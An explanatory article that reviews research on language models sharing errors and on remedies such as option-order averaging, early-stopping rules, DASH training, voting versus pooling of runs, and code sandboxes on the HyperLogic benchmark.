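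Researchers can also measure overlap without looking at which wrong answer each model gave. *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models* (Madhyastha, 2025) took the problems that at least one of two models failed and calculated the share that both failed. For pairs drawn from GPT-5, Grok 4 and two other models, this overlap was 55% to 63% on difficult mathematics.

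If two models each failed a fifth of the problems independently, the overlap would be only 11%, so these models probably share many failures. The most obvious reason is that some problems are harder than others. Part of the overlap may come from the scoring program, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it can't parse its format.

Four weaker OLMo models had a similar overlap of 57% to 62% on GPQA, but their overlap is much less meaningful. These models answered only 23% to 38% of all the multiple-choice questions correctly, and two models that each fail 70% of questions would have an overlap of 54% by chance.

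Models also share errors when they forecast events, not only when they choose among fixed options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. Errors can also correlate because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

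### Why shared errors weaken checks and votes

A second model can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put this into a formula. Suppose two models wrongly accept a share *p₁* and *p₂* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Then:

share of false claims that both accept = *p₁p₂* + ρ × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) × *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

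These are the results when both models have the same error rate:

| False claims each model accepts | Both accept, ρ = 0 | Both accept, ρ = 0.26 | Both accept, ρ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% |

At an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 removes less than a fifth of their shared errors, while halving the error rate removes more than half.

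Those two correlations are averages from a study by Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open models and used probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But models from different families both accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for models from the same family. With another kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but slightly raised the share of false claims that both accepted.

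A more accurate reviewer may therefore help more than one from another developer. Tanveer's outside reviewer did better than the model that reviewed its own solutions, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the reviewer's model family and how much from its ability.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so this check misses the error.

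Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading judge models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

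Voting can make omissions worse. Suppose three models each have an independent 40% chance of listing a difficult roster. There is a 78% chance that at least one lists it, but only a 35% chance that a majority does. If all three tend to miss the same rosters, the chance that at least one lists it falls.

A model may also be especially likely to adopt another system's error when it was already inclined to make that error. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which, of two sources with the same error rate, the one whose mistakes match the receiving model's own likely mistakes does more harm.

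### What a claim about one model needs

To show that one model omits valid cases more often than others, researchers need to give every model the same problems, but that isn't enough. A strong model fails mostly on the hardest problems, while a weak one also fails on easy ones, so the shares of each type of error are calculated from different problems for each model. A fairer comparison would also look at the problems that both models fail.

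Each model should attempt every problem several times, because a single run can't show whether an error is consistent or random. The runs also need to be independent. Ali found that a single model's errors on different questions seemed related only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same example questions.

Comparing models' error patterns requires a large set of problems, not just repeated runs, because one unusual puzzle can produce the same error ten times. If two models each fail 100 different problems and about 40% of the errors are omissions, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points in their shares of omissions could be due to chance.

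A good test would build each model's error profile from half of the problems, using human-checked labels, and then try to identify the models from their errors on the other half. If this works no better than guessing, the profiles are probably noise.

Claims about shared errors need a different comparison with chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often two models give the same wrong answer over repeated runs. It compares that count with the number expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. This accounts for questions on which every model can pick the same wrong option, which researchers might otherwise mistake for a special similarity between two of them.

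Finally, researchers should repeat the test on the next version of the model with the same setup, since even versions with similar names can differ greatly. In Dai and Fan's counting test, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 lost count far sooner than Opus 4.6. A pattern that persists through several versions might come from the developer's training methods, but one found in a single version may disappear in the next.

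## What reduces these errors?

Each remedy addresses only some of these failures. Reordering the options can't restore a roster the model left off its list, and combining several lists doesn't stop a model from abandoning a correct answer.

### Averaging over option orders

Researchers can reduce position bias without changing the model by asking the same question with the options in different orders and averaging the probability that the model gives to each option's content. Using every order of *k* options takes *k*! runs, which is 24 for four options and 120 for five. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng et al., 2023) instead rotates the options so that each appears once in every position, which takes only *k* runs.

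*BayesBench* (2026) proves that rotation cancels position bias exactly if the bias is additive, meaning that each slot adds or subtracts the same amount of probability whatever option it holds. Rotation puts every option in each slot once, so the total adjustment is the same for all of them. If a slot adds more to a plausible option than to an implausible one, the bias doesn't cancel exactly.

Rotation also changes the options' relative order unevenly. In the four rotations of 3, 4, 5 and 6 from the roster question, 3 comes before 4 three times but before 6 only once. If a model's assessment of one option depends on which others came before it, rotation won't average that effect out. Using all 24 orders would put each option before every other exactly half the time. Ok and colleagues note that the share of answers that change under rotation is therefore only a lower bound on the share that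 would change across all orders.

Averaging can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. For a model that always answers A, it leaves a four-way tie.

Ok and colleagues compared two methods that need less computation. PriDe uses 5% of the questions to estimate how much a model favours each letter, then divides that preference out of its answers to the rest. With four options, this takes about 1.15 runs per question. The other method runs each question twice, the second time with the options reversed, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. Both methods need the model's probabilities for the answer letters. The test used open models with up to 72 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first.

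| Method | Gap between best and worst slot | Change in accuracy | Change in questions with the same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and its reverse | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then order and its reverse | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

The last column counts questions on which the model chooses the same wrong option under every rotation. Combining each order of the options with its reverse stopped the answer from changing between rotations on about 16 questions in every 100. The model settled on the correct option for about ten of these and a wrong option for about six. Accuracy rose by less than three points because the model had already answered many of the ten correctly in some orders. For the other six, the wrong option had nearly always been the model's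 most frequent choice before the orders were combined.

Reversing the order of the options also leaves part of the bias in place. It pairs A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D, but not a preference for A and D over B and C. On four-option questions, about half of the average model's letter preference remained.

The leading models may gain little from these methods on ordinary questions. Ok and colleagues gave three closed models MMLU questions, then repeated them in the same order and in a new one. GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer 1.7% of the time in the same order and 1.6% in a new order, compared with 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6-terra and 16.8% and 21.0% for GPT-6-luna. Only GPT-6-luna was clearly more likely to change its answer in a new order. For the other two, averaging over orders would mostly smooth out variation between runs.

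### Stopping before a reversal

Switching reasoning off would prevent reversals during reasoning, but models then lose far more right answers than they gain. When Ku switched it off for the 1,037 older law school questions, GPT-5 lost 38 right answers and gained three, and Claude Opus 4 lost 33 and gained seven.

A stopping rule is meant to cut only the reasoning that isn't useful. A common version forces the model to answer at regular intervals and stops it once the last few answers agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 versions of this rule on traces from two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, working on three sets of mathematics problems. None met any of the three standards for accuracy and token savings that the researchers had set in advance.

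Requiring more answers to agree makes the rule safer but saves fewer tokens:

| Answers that must agree | Tokens saved | Stops on an answer the model later left behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 60% |
| 12 | 32% | 10.6% |
| 24 | 13% | 7.0% |
| 30 | 8% | 7.2% |

When it required 12 matching answers, the rule stopped 216 traces at an answer the model would later have changed. The model would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 of them and replaced one wrong answer with another in 45. Stopping preserved a right answer in only 16, so the rule blocked almost ten corrections for every right answer it kept.

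The rule fails because a model must answer when forced, even if it has not reached a conclusion. On one problem, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before it worked out the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues also used two differently worded requests to force answers from the same point in a trace. In the first tenth of a trace, the two answers differed 54% of the time, compared with 16% near the end. Early agreement may therefore depend partly on using the same wording each time.

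A rule called DEER did much better in the same tests. It prompts the model for a trial answer at a natural break in the reasoning, and ends the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. When both rules saved 28% of the tokens, accuracy fell by 0.5 points with DEER and 6.0 points with the best agreement rule. When they saved 33%, it fell by 2.0 and 8.3 points.

DEER looks less safe in a broader comparison. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tested ten stopping methods on five open models. These are the average scores on mathematics and science questions for DEER and for PUMA, the method proposed in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*. PUMA considers stopping only when new reasoning steps start to repeat earlier ones, and then checks the answer.

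| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | PUMA | Best budget in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.4% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 68.6% | 65.1% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 74.0% | 78.4% | 89.1% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 72.7% | 73.8% | 85.3% |

DEER and PUMA both lowered accuracy for every model. Mo and colleagues had searched for good DEER settings, which may partly explain their better result. For PUMA, Nguyen and colleagues reused a detector trained for the original study, so it may have suited these models poorly. One of the ten methods, Statistical Early Exit, beat full reasoning or almost matched it, but saved few tokens.

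The possible gains of 6 to 10 points from a perfect stopping rule, shown in the last column of the table, include lucky guesses because the rule uses the answer key to find any budget that gives a correct answer. *Settle* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which an early answer must stay correct at every later check. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, stopping at such an answer would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 94.4% and cut the average trace from 4,151 tokens to 1,704.

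Little of that gain can come from preventing reversals, because a trace that ended in a reversal would usually fail the later checks. Many traces probably ran out of tokens before the model answered, which would explain more of the gain. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the gain in accuracy was only 1.4 points, although the rule would still have saved more than half the tokens.

Whether stopping early helps also depends on the task and the model. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often a later attempt in the same trace was wrong after an earlier one had been right. The rate ranged from 0.8% to 9.6% across models on the 2026 AIME problems, but reached 20.6% for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval, a test of whether models recognise false statements. On HaluEval and another factual test, stopping early with DEER raised that model's average accuracy from 54.0% to 56.5%, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 56.9%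 to 46.5%.

Zhou and colleagues tried a rule based on hesitation words, changes in the answer and falling confidence. It kept 97% of peak accuracy on the AIME problems while using 60% of the computation. The reduction is useful, but the model still made slightly more errors than at its best fixed budget.

### Training models to keep right answers

Reinforcement learning usually gives every token in a solution the same credit, based on the final answer. If a model derives the right answer and then abandons it, training penalizes the correct derivation along with the later mistake.

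*Know When to Stop* proposes DASH, a method that assigns credit to segments of the trace. It divides the trace wherever the model states an answer and compares each answer with the correct one. A segment gets positive credit if it leads to a right answer and negative credit if it leads to a wrong one. Each repeated confirmation of the same right answer gets less credit than the last, so the model gains little from continued rechecking.

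The researchers added DASH to a standard training method, GRPO, and to DR-GRPO, a variant that treats long and short solutions more evenly. They also tried a bonus for short correct solutions. These are the results for Nemotron-4B:

| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 60.9% | 55.1% | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.7% |
| GRPO | 67.3% | 53.3% | 61.8% | 45.4% | 57.0% |
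| GRPO with a bonus for short solutions | 66.5% | 56.6% | 58.5% | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0% | 52.6% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 57.5% |
| DR-GRPO | 66.7% | 53.3% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 67.6% | 57.4% | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.5% |

DASH raises average scores only slightly, by 0.5 points over GRPO and 1.3 over DR-GRPO. Adding DASH to GRPO raised the scores of two other models by 1.5 and 4.1 points. Adding it to DR-GRPO left solution length almost unchanged, so it did not save tokens.

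With DASH, the model seemed to keep its ability to correct itself. It used phrases that announce a new approach 41% less often than with DR-GRPO alone, and phrases that point out a contradiction 13% more often. The bonus for short solutions, by contrast, lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by more than three points.

These results don't establish that DASH works by preventing reversals, because counting phrases doesn't show how many right answers the model abandoned. The researchers report that abandoned right answers were most common on AIME 2025, yet adding DASH to DR-GRPO lowered accuracy there by 2.8 points. That drop could be chance, since AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. DASH also needs answers that a program can find and check partway through a trace, so it suits mathematics better than open-ended questions. Nemotron-4B scored 1.7 points lower on the easier MATH-500 problems after this training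 than before any of it.

### Voting and pooling

When a model leaves valid cases off a list, running it several times can help. The result depends on whether the lists are combined by voting, which keeps only the cases that appear on most of them, or by pooling, which keeps every case that appears on any of them.

Suppose five runs make independent errors:

| Error in a single run | Chance in one run | After a majority vote | After pooling |
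|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a hard valid case | 60% | 68% | 8% |
| Omits an easier valid case | 20% | 6% | 0.03% |
| Includes a particular invalid case | 10% | 1% | 41% |

A majority vote across runs, like a vote across several models, usually drops a case that most of them miss. Pooling the five runs loses a case only if all of them miss it, but it also includes any invalid case that appears in even one run.

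The 8% figure is correct only if the runs are independent. Suppose instead that a model always misses half of the valid cases and misses each of the others 20% of the time. Its average omission rate is still 60%, but a pooled list from five runs will miss about half the cases, because extra runs don't recover the ones it always misses.

Ku's test of majority voting gives some idea of how often models repeat an error across runs, although it used law school questions that each have only one answer. Eight models answered every question five times. On the 1,037 older questions, voting raised the scores of the six stronger models by 0.4 to 1.7 points compared with their first answers. Each of those six gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions. Ku concludes that these models mostly repeat their errors, so voting can correct few of them.

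That conclusion is too strong for some of the models. The gains were small partly because there were few errors to correct. GPT-5 got about 28 questions wrong on its first answer, and voting corrected 18 of them without making any right answers wrong. Its first answers may have been unusually poor, since they scored 97.3%, compared with 98.8% in a separate single run. The conclusion fits QwQ-32B better. Voting corrected only 11 of its roughly 57 errors and made seven right answers wrong.

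The two small models gained more from voting, at 3.9 and 4.9 points, but voting also made many of their correct answers wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it corrected 98 wrong answers and made 58 correct ones wrong.

Picking the run with the best reasoning may work better than counting votes. Ku trained a copy of this model to score reasoning against the official explanations, then took the answer from whichever of five runs scored highest. On the 77 questions of the newest test, this method scored 63.6%, compared with 55.8% for voting and 51.9% for a single answer. The advantage over voting is only six questions, so the method needs a larger test. In the nine cases where scoring succeeded and voting failed, only one or two of the five runs had chosen the right answer.

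Combining a model's lists from several runs could help Claude Opus 5 on *HyperLogic*, where it mostly erred by omitting valid cases. But the combined list needs a filter to remove invalid cases. Without one, combining lists could make GPT-5.6 Sol's answers worse, because that model included invalid cases about as often as it omitted valid ones. Zhang, Peng and colleagues ran each model three times but reported average scores, not results for combined lists.

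If a puzzle has explicit rules, a program can filter the pooled list. For example, it can reject the roster 1-2-3 because Ana may not take shift 1. But a model can be a poor filter for its own suggestions, as the failed attempt to repair lists of synonyms showed.

### Letting code do the search

A model can avoid having to combine incomplete lists by writing a program that generates every arrangement, tests each one against every rule, and counts those that pass. The program won't skip a case or lose count if the code is correct and there are few enough arrangements to search. This works very well when the rule is simple and explicit, as when models wrote a short function instead of listing words themselves.

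The harder tier of *HyperLogic* tests code on problems where the rules are much less obvious. Each of its 100 problems has one question and a long background text. The problems allow too many combinations for a model to list in its working, and the rules connect the parts so that it can't solve them separately. Models answered directly, worked in a sandbox where they could write and run code, or worked in a sandbox that also had a library for stating logical rules. These are averages over three runs:

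| Model | Direct answer | Code sandbox | Sandbox with logic library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0% | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3% | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0% | 26.0% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0% | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 31.3% |

The sandbox raised scores by 16.7 to 40.1 points, far more than any other remedy here, but the problems were designed to be too large to solve without tools. The sandbox also gave models internet access, so the gain may not come from running code alone.

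The library helped five models and hurt two, but some of those changes are too small to mean much. Kimi K3's average rose by 1.7 points, while its scores with the library had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across the three runs. GLM-5.3's gain of 10.6 points is more convincing.

Even the best result leaves 43% of the problems unsolved, because a program can only apply the rules it is given. Suppose a model misreads the rule that Ana can't take shift 1 and writes code that also bars her from shift 2. The program will search all six arrangements and return two rosters instead of four. If the model leaves the rule out, the program will return all six. The first mistake causes omissions and an under-count, and the second causes over-inclusions, even though the program searches and counts correctly.

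This difficulty remains with a logic library, because the model still has to express each rule in the library's language. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro mistranslated a rule and the solver returned a precise but wrong answer.

The hardest question types for the models also suggest that searching is only part of the problem. With a sandbox, the models averaged 57.1% on problems about who is lying and who is telling the truth, but only 15.3% when they had to find a set of contradictory rules in which removing any one rule ends the contradiction. To find such a set, a model has to translate every rule correctly, since one mistranslation can create a contradiction or hide a real one.

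Comparing two independent translations can expose some of these mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each translated the benchmark's questions, and when their answers differed, the reviewers found that just one translation needed correction in 81.1% of cases. But matching answers don't rule out mistakes, because the two models also shared some misreadings.
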